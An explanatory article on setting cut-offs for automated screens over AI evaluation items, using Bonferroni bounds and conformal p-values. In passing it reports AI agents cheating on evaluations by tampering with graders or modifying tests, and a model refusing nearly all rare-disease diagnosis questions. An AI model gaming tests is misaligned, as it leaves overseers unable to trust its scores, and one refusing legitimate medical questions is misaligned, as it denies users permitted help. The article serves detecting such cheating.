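# Controlling the expected number of false flags when automated screens are run over AI evaluation items

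## Screens, cut-offs and false flags

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, and how it behaves, by setting it tasks and scoring the results. Evaluators usually group tasks into benchmarks, which are fixed sets that often contain thousands of them. A task may have a wrong answer key, ask for something dangerous, or have answers that have leaked onto the internet. An AI agent may also earn a high score by tampering with the grader instead of doing the task. A careful reader can spot most of these problems, but nobody has time to read everything, so evaluators first screen the material with software.

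An automated screen gives each evaluation item a score, with higher scores meaning more suspect, and flags every item that scores above a cut-off. The item may be a benchmark question, a task or a transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines a transcript as the log of one attempt at a task, containing the instructions, the model's commentary and reasoning, its calls to tools and what the tools returned. Screens sometimes flag items that are fine, and when nearly all the items are fine, even a small rate of these false flags produces a long list of them. The problem is to set the cut-off so that the average number of false flags stays below a limit the evaluator chose beforehand.

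### What screens look like in practice

A misuse classifier estimates from the text of a question whether an answer would help someone do harm. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs such classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, and benchmark questions pass through them like any other request. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ran its suite on Fable 5, the safeguards triggered on about 8% of all tasks and on 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch and accepted many false positives because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It has since cut the biology blocks by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, so the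 June rates no longer describe the model.

Refusal rates were higher on medical benchmarks than on general ones. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions in MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, and 1,115 of the 1,122 in RareBench, which asks for diagnoses of rare diseases. Two older Claude models refused almost none. The RareBench refusals contained no text, which is consistent with a block that acts before the model answers, though the experiment could not confirm that a classifier was the cause. Whatever the cause, it is very unlikely that 99% of rare-disease diagnoses are hazardous.

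Other screens use only the record of which models answered each question correctly, not the question's wording. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used answers from between 40 and 91 models on each of nine benchmarks. If a benchmark measures a single ability, models that get one question right should tend to get the others right too, so each question should correlate positively with the rest. If strong models miss a question that weak models pass, its answer key or grader may be faulty. For one question about the price of popsicles, the grader accepted seven dollars written as 7 but rejected 7.00. The score is the question's average correlation with the others, with the sign reversed so that higher means more suspect. Truong and colleagues set the cut-off to flag the fifty most suspect questions on each benchmark, which experts then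 read. On the best of the nine benchmarks, 84% of the fifty were faulty, leaving eight false flags. The method can also go wrong when a benchmark mixes several abilities, because a sound question can then correlate negatively with the others.

The usual screen for transcripts is a language model with a set of instructions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, has three different models read each transcript and rate their confidence, from 1 to 10, that the agent cheated. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) counts an average of 5 or more as a detection. A cut-off can also be implicit in the instructions. The judge prompt for *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark that measures how often models exploit faulty tests, requires a one-word verdict, "cheating" or "legit", and includes an instruction to answer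 "cheating" when unsure. Like a low cut-off, that instruction will catch more cheats and also flag more honest runs.

### The running example

An evaluator screens m items. A target item has the property the screen is meant to detect, such as a wrong answer key or cheating. The other items are clean, and the evaluator does not know their number, m₀. The screen flags R items, of which V are clean and therefore false flags. The false-positive rate is the probability that the screen flags a clean item. The false-flag budget, γ, is the largest average value of V that the evaluator will accept.

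Now take 10,000 items, of which 100 are targets, and a screen that catches 80% of targets with a false-positive rate of 5%. Both figures sound respectable. On average the screen does this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean items | V = 495 | 9,405 | m₀ = 9,900 |
| Target items | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| All items | R = 575 | 9,425 | m = 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags are right, or about 14%, even though the screen performs as advertised. There are 99 clean items for every target, so wrongly flagging 5% of the clean items produces 495 false flags, far more than the 80 correct ones from catching 80% of the targets. In general, if a fraction π of the items are targets, the screen catches a fraction t of them, and the false-positive rate is f, then the share of flags that are right is about πt / (πt + (1 − π)f). When π is small, false flags far outnumber correct ones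 unless f is small too.

Real values of π can be lower than the 1% assumed here. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, searched the agency's old logs for runs that had succeeded through cheating. They identified such runs in 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and in 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities. Both figures are lower bounds. If π were 0.3%, about 5% of the example screen's flags would be correct, compared with about 45% if π were 4.8%.

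The other lever is the false-positive rate. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a screen at Anthropic in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation straight after responding. It flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If those rates carried over to the running example, the screen would raise 78 true flags and 99 false ones, so 44% would be right. Cutting the false-positive rate to a fifth roughly triples the share of correct flags. (The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it may not be the share of truly harmful conversations caught.)

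Overall accuracy hides all of this. The 5% screen is right on 9,485 of the 10,000 items, or 95%, but a screen that flagged nothing would be right on 99%. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), a review of tools that check exam questions, finds that high accuracy in published results can conceal weak performance on flawed items. It cites Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose F1 score for detecting writing flaws (F1 combines the share of flaws caught with the share of flags that are right) was 0.66 on annotated benchmark questions and 0.39 on educational ones. A catch rate and a false-positive rate measured on one collection of items may therefore be poor guides to another.

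### Four ways to count the mistakes

The American statistician John Tukey, in a 1953 manuscript on multiple comparisons, separated three quantities that people still run together: the error rate for a single test, the expected number of errors in a whole family of tests, and the probability of at least one error in the family. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg added the false discovery rate in 1995, together with a procedure for controlling it. For a screen the four measures are:

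- The error rate per item is the probability that the screen flags a given clean item, which is the false-positive rate again: 0.05 in the running example.
- The expected number of false flags, which statisticians call the per-family error rate, is the average of V over repetitions of the whole procedure: 495.
- The familywise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1: for practical purposes 1, since if the screen errs independently on each item, the chance of no false flags at all is below one in 10^220.
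- The false discovery rate is the average of V/R, counted as zero when the screen flags nothing: about 0.86.

The probability of flagging a given clean item does not depend on the number of items, but the expected number of false flags grows in proportion to the number of clean items. *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024) uses the example of 100 tests at a level of 0.05, where the familywise rate, the probability of at least one false flag, is 0.99 and the expected count is 5. Because the familywise rate cannot exceed 1, it no longer distinguishes a bad screen from a much worse one once it gets close to 1. The expected count has no such ceiling, so a budget of γ = 5 or γ = 50 makes sense.

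The false discovery rate is an average over repetitions, so 200 significant results at a rate of 5% may include 3 false ones or 30. Lazic (2021), in *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives*, is therefore too definite in saying that 10 of them are false. Lazic also revives a rough check that Steinfatt proposed in 1979, which divides the expected number of false positives by the observed number of positive results. With 1,000 tests at 0.05 and 68 positive results, this gives 50/68, or 74%, which means that about three quarters of the positive results are false, not about a quarter as Lazic says. The check suits screens because it needs only numbers the evaluator has. In the running example, an evaluator who does not know m₀ would use m instead and get 500/575, or 87%, close to the true 86%.

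The right measure depends on what happens to a flagged item. A reviewer with limited hours needs the expected count, because every false flag takes time to check. At ten minutes each, 495 false flags take more than 80 hours. The second wastes as much time as the first, and Lazic recommends the per-family rate over the familywise rate for such cases, reserving the familywise rate for situations where further errors matter little after the first. Such a reviewer may reasonably accept an expected count well above 1. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI deliberately began developing its transcript screen with "overzealous" reviewer models and had people weed out the false positives, because it was more worried about missing some kinds of cheating entirely.

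Someone who deletes flagged items without reading them has more reason to care about the false discovery rate, which is the share of deletions that were mistakes. In the running example, 86 of every 100 deleted questions would have been fine. The deleted questions would also not be a random sample. On MedQA, Okonkwo and colleagues found that 92% of the questions Fable 5 refused came from Step 1, the basic-science part of the licensing exam, compared with 45% of those it answered. Dropping the refused questions would therefore leave an exam with less basic science in it.

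Choosing an error rate is harder when the screen is used to accuse a model, because the right one depends on exactly what the evaluator claims. Suppose an evaluator runs the 5% screen over 15 transcripts from a model that never cheats, and will announce that the model cheats if any transcript is flagged. If the transcripts are independent, the chance of a false announcement is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. With 100 transcripts it is 99%. Since one false flag is enough to trigger the announcement, the rate to control is the familywise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false flag.

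Rubin accepts that much, but argues that a claim about one particular test needs no correction for the others, even if a researcher runs millions of them side by side, because the other tests don't change its error rate. This is true, but the 5% is the probability of a flag given that the transcript is clean. Anyone accused will care about the probability that the transcript is clean given the flag, which is 86% for a typical flag in the running example. So when cheating is rare, a low error rate per item does not justify an accusation on its own. Some evaluators do act on flags. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes how PaperBench, a benchmark that asks agents to replicate research papers, uses a judge that searches the logs for forbidden web addresses and marks the offending runs for review and disqualification.

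### What counts as clean

Every number so far assumes that each item is either clean or a target. Somebody has to decide which, and that decision can change the numbers more than any adjustment of the cut-off. *BenchMarker* (2026), by Balepur and colleagues, is a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, it marked 9% of the questions as flawed if a flaw means that the answer options reveal the answer, 45% if it means contamination, 64% if it means at least two writing faults, and 84% if any of the three counts.

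The definition of a defect can greatly change the number of false flags. Truong and colleagues examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, and judged about 30 of them invalid. Roughly 28 had a grading problem, where the automatic grader marked correct answers wrong, and only about two had an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. A screen that flagged exactly those 30 would make no false flags if grading problems count as defects. Under the narrower definition used by an earlier revision of GSM8K, which covers only ambiguity and wrong keys, the same screen would make about 28 false flags among 98 clean items, a false-positive rate of about 29%.

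A definition of misconduct must also specify whose intentions count. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, so that the score stops being a valid measurement. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* adds that the evaluator's intent is what counts, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or could have known better. Under the ImpossibleBench prompt, an agent that modifies the tests is cheating even if the tests are wrong. An agent that repairs a broken test and openly says so might therefore be a target item under one definition and a clean one under the other.

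Writing the definition down can also improve the screen. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench told agents not to look up additional vulnerability details online, although its evaluators thought agents could reasonably download and inspect the target software's source code. The new instructions allow the download but forbid looking up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. After CAISI made this and similar changes to its task prompts, its transcript screen produced fewer false positives.

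## How a per-item error rate bounds the expected count

Suppose the evaluator has settled what counts as clean and can check no more than five false flags, on average, among the 10,000 items. The expected number of false flags is the false-positive rate times m₀, the number of clean items. Since m₀ cannot exceed 10,000, a rate of 5 in 10,000 keeps the expected number at or below five. We still need to explain why this multiplication stays correct when the screen's mistakes are related to one another, and how far the actual count can stray from its average.

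To hold the false-positive rate at a chosen level, the evaluator has to know how often clean items get high scores. A raw score, such as a confidence rating of 7 from CAISI's reviewer models, doesn't show how often an honest run would get the same score. A p-value is roughly the probability that a clean item would score at least as high as the item being tested, so small p-values are suspicious. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, define it as the strictest level at which a test would still reject, and prove that for a clean item, the probability of a p-value at or below u is at most u, for every u. A p-value with this property is called valid. One way to get valid p-values is to compare each score with the scores of items known to be clean.

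### The proof

The evaluator picks a budget γ and flags every item whose p-value is at or below γ/m. For each clean item i, let Iᵢ be 1 if the screen flags it and 0 if not, so that V is the sum of the Iᵢ over the m₀ clean items. Then, with every sum running over the clean items only:

E[V] = Σ E[Iᵢ] = Σ P(pᵢ ≤ γ/m) ≤ m₀ × γ/m ≤ γ

The first equality holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The second holds because a quantity that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has an average of q. The first inequality applies validity, with u = γ/m, to each clean item, and the last follows from m₀ ≤ m. With γ = 5, each item's level is 0.0005, and the average number of false flags is at most 9,900 × 0.0005 = 4.95. The 5% screen in the running example follows the same rule with γ = 500, which is why it raised 495 false flags.

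The first equality makes independence unnecessary. For example, a screen might wrongly flag each of two clean items one time in ten. If the two mistakes always coincide, a tenth of screenings produce two false flags and the rest produce none, for an average of 0.2. If they never coincide, a fifth of screenings produce one false flag and the rest produce none, which also averages 0.2. Dale, Rodu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Gluttony*, work through the same two-test case for every degree of dependence in between and show that the chance of two errors rises with dependence while the mean stays the same.

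### The Bonferroni rule as a bound on a count

The cut-off γ/m is known as the Bonferroni correction. Researchers normally use it with γ = 0.05, to keep the chance of any false positives below 5%. That guarantee follows from the proof above, because the probability that V is at least 1 cannot exceed the average of V.

The correction has a reputation for being far too cautious when there are thousands of tests. Gordon, Glazko and colleagues (2007), in *Control of the Mean Number of False Discoveries*, attribute this to the customary choice of γ, not to the rule itself. Since an expected count may exceed 1, they let γ be any number from 0 to m and call the result the extended Bonferroni procedure. In their example, setting γ = 0.6 for 40,000 tests guarantees only a 40% chance of no false positives, which is of little use, but it also limits the expected number of false positives to 0.6, which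 is still strict. An evaluator who raises γ from 0.05 to 5 makes the level for each item a hundred times more lenient.

A limit on the expected number of false flags also rules out Holm's procedure, a popular refinement of Bonferroni's. *Multiple testing* (2026) notes that Holm's procedure is uniformly better than Bonferroni's at controlling the familywise error rate. It compares the smallest p-value with γ/m, the next smallest with γ/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose two clean items have independent p-values, uniform between 0 and 1, and γ = 1. Bonferroni's procedure flags each item if its p-value is at most 1/2, which gives one false flag on average. Holm's procedure flags the item with the smaller p-value if that value is at most 1/2, which happens with probability 3/4. It then compares the other p-value with 1, so it always flags that item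 too. The average is 1.5 false flags, which exceeds the limit of 1.

Gordon and colleagues point out that the expected count is exactly (m₀/m)γ when the clean p-values are uniform. If every item is clean, Bonferroni therefore already reaches the limit of γ, and a rule that flags the same items and sometimes a few more must exceed it.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the clean items' p-values are valid. If these p-values actually fall below 0.0005 with probability 0.002, four times the nominal rate, the expected number of false flags in the running example also quadruples, from 4.95 to 19.8. The assumption can be relaxed slightly, because the proof uses only the sum of the clean items' probabilities of being flagged. A screen that flags clean chemistry questions somewhat too often and clean history questions too rarely can still stay within budget.

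The evaluator must also fix the rule before seeing the scores, because γ/m is a constant in the proof. An evaluator who sets the cut-off at the smallest p-value in the batch will always flag at least one item. The number of items must stay fixed too, because screening another 10,000 at the same level doubles the bound. Three separate screens with a budget of 5 each can raise up to 15 false flags on average, and this limit holds even if the screens tend to make the same mistakes.

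The proof does not assume independence, and it does not require knowing m₀ because it replaces m₀ with m. This replacement makes the screen stricter than necessary when m₀ is smaller than m. *A New Approach for Large Scale Multiple Testing* (2018) describes an "oracle" version for someone who knows m₀ and can use γ/m₀ instead, which also works under any dependence. In the running example, this would raise the level by only 1%. It would matter much more on a collection like MMLU, where 84% of the questions have a flaw under BenchMarker's broadest definition. There, a budget of 5 limits the expected number of false flags to 0.8, so the screen is about six times stricter than it needs to be. An "adaptive" version estimates m₀ from the p-values, but the paper gives the guarantee for that version only when the p-values are independent.

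The proof assumes nothing about target items, so nobody has to model what cheating or a wrong answer key looks like. For the same reason, the bound is not evidence that a screen works. A screen that ignored the items and drew each p-value uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would meet the budget, but it would be no more likely to flag a target item than any other.

### Unequal levels

The proof also works when items have different levels. Suppose item i has level aᵢ, the m levels add up to γ, and item i is flagged if pᵢ ≤ aᵢ. The expected number of false flags is then at most the sum of the aᵢ over the clean items, which is at most γ. Statisticians usually write the levels in terms of weights, aᵢ = wᵢγ/m, where the weights average one. *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (Roeder and Wasserman, 2009) reviews this method for the familywise error rate in genetics.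 Any non-negative weights that average one control that rate, and they also keep the expected number of false flags at or below γ.

Unequal levels make sense when missing a target is worse for some items than for others. For example, an evaluator screening for hazardous questions may care far more about virology than about geography. Unequal levels also make sense when the evaluator has reason to expect targets among particular items, such as a batch of questions that nobody has reviewed.

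Suppose 500 of the 10,000 items get ten times the weight of the rest. With γ = 5, their cut-off becomes nearly seven times as lenient, rising from 0.0005 to about 0.0034, while the cut-off for the other 9,500 becomes about 30% stricter, falling to about 0.00034. The favoured items can then produce up to 1.7 false flags on average and the others up to 3.3, so the expected total is still at most 5.

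Roeder and Wasserman tried this same pattern, with 5% of the tests getting ten times the weight, on simulated genetic data with 20 weak but real signals among 100,000 tests. Equal weights found two of the signals, and the unequal weights found five, even though they came from a second simulated data set that pointed only vaguely to the right regions. They also show that bad guesses reduce detection only slightly if a few items get large weights and the rest stay close to one. This is one synthetic example with weak signals, so the size of the gain may not carry over to screens. *Optimal Multiple Testing Under a Gaussian Prior on the Effect Sizes* (2015) calculates what ideal weights could achieve when real signals are sparse. The chance of detection rises by at least half for most of the effect sizes considered, and three- or fourfold at best. These figures are an upper limit, because ideal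 weights depend on knowing where the signals are.

Weights make the list of flags harder to interpret. Roeder and Wasserman describe a study of nicotine dependence that gave ten times the weight to variants in one group of receptor genes. That group made up 15% of the variants tested but 78% of those selected. The receptor genes may matter more, but the weighting alone would produce some of the gap, because it made those variants easier to select. Similarly, an evaluator who gives virology questions more weight cannot conclude that they are worse just because they make up most of the flags.

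### How far the count can stray from its average

A budget of γ = 1 limits the average number of false flags to one. It does not mean that each screening will produce about one. Without further assumptions, the most that can be said comes from Markov's inequality:

P(V ≥ k) ≤ E[V]/k ≤ γ/k

If the number of false flags, V, reached 20 in more than 5% of screenings, those screenings alone would push the average above 1. So when the expected count is held to at most γ = 1, the chance of 20 or more false flags is at most 5%.

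If the screen errs independently on each item, the number of false flags approaches a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare, unrelated events, as the number of items grows, as Clarke and Hall (2009) note for false rejections in *Robustness of multiple testing procedures against dependence*. With a mean of γ, the chance of no false flags is then e^(−γ). At γ = 1 that is 37%, so about 63% of screenings produce at least one false flag, 8% produce three or more, and 0.4% produce five or more. Spjotvoll (1972), in *On the Optimality of Some Multiple Comparison Procedures*, recommended choosing γ by looking at the probability of no false rejections when every hypothesis is true. An evaluator who trusts independence and wants a 90% chance of no false flags would need γ to be about 0.1.

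But evaluation items are often near-copies of each other. A benchmark may contain many questions built from one template, and evaluators often run an agent on the same task many times. Suppose 10,000 clean transcripts consist of 20 attempts at each of 500 tasks, and the attempts at a task are so similar that the screen flags either all 20 or none. With γ = 1, it flags each group with probability 0.0001. The expected number of false flags is still 500 × 0.0001 × 20 = 1. The chance of no false flags is 0.9999^500, or 95%, and the other 5% of screenings raise 20 or more. The table compares this case with independent errors and with Markov's limit.

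| False flags, at least | Markov's limit | Independent items | Groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 63% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 5% | practically 0 | 4.9% |
| 40 | 2.5% | practically 0 | 0.1% |

At 20 false flags, the grouped items nearly reach Markov's limit. Lehmann and Romano construct a case that reaches it exactly by picking k of the items at random and giving them all the same p-value. So nobody can improve on γ/k in general without assuming something about how the errors are related.

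Without knowing how errors on different items depend on each other, the evaluator has to set a much stricter per-item level. If the evaluator wants at most a 5% chance of 20 or more false flags, Markov's inequality guarantees this only when γ, the bound on the expected number of false flags, is at most 1. If the items were independent, the Poisson distribution would allow a γ of about 13, so the level for every item could be about 13 times as high.

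Whether the grouped screen is better than the independent one depends on the measure. Its familywise error rate is 5%, compared with 63% for the independent screen. Dale and colleagues argue that this comparison is misleading and suggest a measure from the insurance industry, the average amount by which a loss exceeds some limit. If a reviewer has time to check five false flags, independent errors exceed that limit by an average of 0.0007 flags per screening, and grouped errors by 0.76. If one screen has the smaller average excess at every possible limit, then everyone who dislikes risk should prefer it, at least if they care only about the number of errors.

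Errors can also cluster when the items are unrelated. Dale and colleagues simulated comparing seven ineffective treatments with a control group 10,000 times. With a separate control group for each treatment, 69% of runs had no errors and 0.4% had three or more. With one shared control group, 77% had no errors, but 2.9% had three or more. Both designs averaged about 0.36 errors per run. A shared control group that is unusual by chance makes every treatment compared with it look different, and a screen that judges every item against the same clean examples can go wrong in the same way.

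Owen (2005) warns more generally in *Variance of the number of false discoveries* that dependence can greatly change the variance of the count, so a formula that assumes independence is inadequate. In the example with 500 tasks, the standard deviation is 1 for independent transcripts and about 4.5 for grouped ones.

Clarke and Hall are more optimistic, at least for tests in which neighbouring results share some of their random noise. They find that the clumps disappear as the number of tests and the cut-off rise together, unless the noise has very heavy tails. With lighter tails, a result usually passes a high cut-off because several moderate disturbances coincide, which rarely happens again for its neighbour, whereas a single huge disturbance from a very heavy tail can push several neighbours over together. This is somewhat reassuring for items that are only loosely related, but it doesn't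 apply to near-duplicates, because in Clarke and Hall's model every test has at least a little noise that any given neighbour lacks, and a copy has none of its own.

It may be better to count near-duplicates in groups. If a reviewer can dismiss 20 almost identical flags after reading one, a mistake wastes only one reading. The evaluator can then draw one attempt at random from each of the 500 tasks and flag it if its p-value is at most 1/500. This keeps the expected number of false flags at 1 and makes the level 20 times as lenient. The method works for a property that all the attempts share, such as a broken grader, but works badly for cheating. If an agent cheats on only one of its 20 attempts, a single random draw will miss that attempt 95% of the time.

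## Setting the cut-off from items known to be clean

The Bonferroni rule needs a valid p-value for every item, but screens produce scores. Many of these scores look like probabilities, but a classifier's score estimates how likely the item is to be a target, while a p-value is how often clean items score at least that high. A score of 0.9995 therefore can't be read as a p-value of 0.0005. A classifier could rate one clean item in fifty at 0.9995 or above, and then a screen meant to raise five false flags in 10,000 items would raise about 200.

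Even an accurate probability differs from a p-value, because it depends on how common hazardous items are. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of hazardous and harmless questions, and 90% of the questions it rates at 0.9 in that mixture are hazardous. A rating of 0.9 then multiplies the odds of a hazard by nine. In a benchmark with one hazardous question for every 99 harmless ones, the odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99, so only about 8% of the questions with that rating are hazardous. A p-value doesn't have this problem, because it compares an item's score only with the scores of clean items.

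### From scores to p-values

To find out how clean items score, the evaluator collects n of them, called the calibration set, and runs the same screen on them. For a new item with score s,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration items score at least as high as the new item, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Statisticians call this a conformal p-value, after conformal prediction, a method for attaching error guarantees to any predictive model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces the method to work by Gammerman, Vovk and others in the late 1990s.

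The only assumption about the data needed to prove this p-value valid is that a new item, if clean, is exchangeable with the calibration items. This means that shuffling the n + 1 scores would not change their joint distribution. The assumption holds when the evaluator draws all the items independently from one source, or at random from one pool.

Suppose first that no two scores are equal, and rank the n + 1 scores from highest to lowest. Every order is equally likely, so the new item is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places. If it lands in place r, then r − 1 calibration scores are above it and its p-value is r/(n + 1). This p-value is at most a only if r is at most a(n + 1), which is true for at most a(n + 1) of the n + 1 places. The probability that the p-value is at most a is therefore at most a.

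The bound still holds when scores are tied. Let each item's count be the number of scores among the n + 1 that are at least as high as its own, including its own. At most j items can have a count of j or less, because the count for the lowest-scoring of them includes them all. Since each of the n + 1 items is equally likely to be the new one, the new item's count is j or less with probability at most j/(n + 1).

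The 1 in the numerator counts the new item itself. Without it, an item that scored higher than the whole calibration set would get a p-value of zero. That p-value would not be valid, because a clean item scores that high with probability 1/(n + 1) when there are no ties, and a valid p-value has no chance of being zero for a clean item.

The evaluator must also finalize the screen before scoring the calibration set. A classifier trained on those same items would probably give them unusually low scores, making new clean items look suspicious by comparison. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, warn that several widely used anomaly detectors are unsuitable because they do not apply a fixed scoring function after training. If the screen is a language model, the evaluator must score the calibration set again after any change to the prompt or the model.

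All the items in a batch share one calibration set, so their p-values are correlated. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every p-value in the batch comes out too small. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, calculate that the correlation between two clean items' p-values is only 1/(n + 2) for continuous scores, but even this can greatly increase false alarms in a method that combines many p-values. Fisher's combination test, which checks whether a batch contains any outliers, gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5% when the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set. The Bonferroni bound still holds because it is valid under any dependence.

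### How many clean items the rule needs

With conformal p-values, the Bonferroni cut-off of γ/m becomes a short recipe:

1. Fix the screen, the budget γ and the number of items m.
2. Score the n calibration items and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Calculate γ(n + 1)/m and round down to get k.
4. Flag every item that scores strictly above the k-th largest calibration score. If k is 0, flag nothing.

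An item scores above the k-th largest calibration score when fewer than k calibration scores are at least as high as its own, so its p-value is at most k/(n + 1). Adding up over the clean items gives

E[V] ≤ m₀ × k/(n + 1) ≤ γ

When the calibration set is small, rounding down can prevent the screen from flagging anything. For 10,000 items and γ = 1, k reaches 1 only when n + 1 reaches 10,000, so the evaluator needs at least 9,999 clean items. With 9,998, the smallest possible p-value is 1/9,999, just above the required 0.0001. A budget of γ = 5 lowers the minimum to 1,999 clean items. The screen from the running example, with its false-positive rate of 5%, needs only 19.

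In general, n must be at least m/γ − 1. At a budget of 1, the evaluator needs about as many known clean items as there are items to screen. If someone has to read each item for ten minutes to confirm that it is clean, 9,999 items take nearly 1,700 hours, so the rule only saves work if the evaluator can reuse the set for later batches. Clean items from elsewhere may be easier to obtain, but they may score differently from the items being screened.

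A larger calibration set doesn't always lower the cut-off. With γ = 5 and 3,000 clean items, γ(n + 1)/m is 1.5, so k is still 1 and the expected count is at most 3.3, which leaves a third of the budget unused. The evaluator could use the full budget by discarding 1,001 calibration items at random, or by finding another 999 to bring k up to 2.

Near-copies add much less to a calibration set than separate items do. If the set consists of 20 nearly identical attempts at each of 500 tasks, a clean transcript from a new task will outscore all 10,000 about once in 501 times, rather than once in 10,001 as the formula implies.

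### The calibration set in hand

The bound on E[V] holds on average over calibration sets as well as batches. An evaluator usually has just one calibration set, and if its highest scores happen to be low, the cut-off will be too low for every batch.

The false-positive rate varies from one calibration set to another, and its distribution is known when scores are continuous and draws are independent. For each of the n calibration items, the share of all clean items that score higher is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The cut-off is the k-th largest calibration score, so its false-positive rate is the k-th smallest of these n numbers. As Bates and colleagues explain, this rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, whose mean is k/(n + 1).

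With k = 1 and n = 9,999, the rate exceeds x with probability (1 − x)^9,999, which equals 5% when x is about 0.0003. So one calibration set in twenty gives an expected count of about 3 or more false flags on 10,000 clean items, although the budget is 1. Half of all calibration sets give an expected count below 0.7. The table shows the same calculation for other calibration set sizes, again with 10,000 clean items.

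| Clean calibration items | Budget γ | k | Expected count, averaged over calibration sets | Expected count that one set in twenty exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,999 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 9,999 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9.2 |
| 9,999 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 49,999 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 99,999 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.6 |

The relative spread is about 1/√k, where k is the number of calibration scores at or above the cut-off, so it hardly depends on the total number of calibration scores. An evaluator who only just meets the minimum has k = 1, so a single item determines the cut-off.

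Chance variation in the calibration set also makes false flags cluster. Suppose all 10,000 items in the batch are clean, with k = 1 and n = 9,999. The screen raises five or more false flags when the five highest of all 19,999 scores belong to the batch, which has a probability of about 1/2⁵, or 3%. If the false-positive rate were exactly 0.0001 and the items independent, that probability would be 0.4%.

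An evaluator who collects a new calibration set for each batch can rely on the average, because lucky and unlucky sets even out, but one who reuses a single set cannot. If that set gives three times the intended rate, every later batch will have about three times as many false flags as intended. Bates and colleagues give the example of a company that buys one expensive set of clean data and builds a detector on it. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the average guarantee needs only exchangeability, while the Beta result, which is used to judge a particular set, needs the stronger assumption of independent draws from one distribution. Without such draws, the scores in even a very large calibration set may not come close to the true distribution.

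### Holding the rate for 95% of calibration sets

A stricter rule keeps the false-positive rate at or below a limit α for all but a small fraction δ of calibration sets. It comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, which keeps one kind of error below a fixed limit and minimizes the other. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) introduced the rule as an "umbrella algorithm" that works with any scoring method.

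To derive it, let q be the score that a share α of clean items exceed. The screen's false-positive rate is above α when its cut-off, the k-th largest calibration score, lies below q. This happens when fewer than k of the n calibration scores exceed q. Each does so independently with probability α, so

P(rate > α) = Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1

The evaluator picks the largest k for which this probability is at most δ. Even the strictest choice, k = 1, fails with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so the calibration set must contain at least log δ / log(1 − α) items. For a rate of 0.0001 and 95% confidence, that is 29,956 clean items. Guarding against an unlucky calibration set makes the screen stricter on average. With that many items and k = 1, the expected number of false flags on 10,000 clean items averages 0.33 across calibration sets, about a third of the 1 that the target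 rate allows.

The rule requires far fewer clean items at the levels common in the classification literature. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restates it with a default of 0.1 for both α and δ, for which 22 clean items are enough. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the requirement applies only to the clean items held out from training, so more training data doesn't reduce the minimum. The 2016 paper adds that a user with too few held-out items has to raise α or δ. With 9,999 clean items, the evaluator could keep δ at 5% and accept a rate of 0.0003, or keep the rate at 0.0001 and accept a 37% chance of exceeding it.

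Both numbers are valid only if the clean items really are clean. If some are undetected targets, they will tend to score high and push the cut-off up. The screen then raises fewer false flags than the budget allows and misses more targets. With k = 1, a single high-scoring target in the calibration set is enough to do this. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) finds that the umbrella algorithm becomes too conservative when some labels are wrong, and proposes a version that chooses a lower cut-off to compensate.

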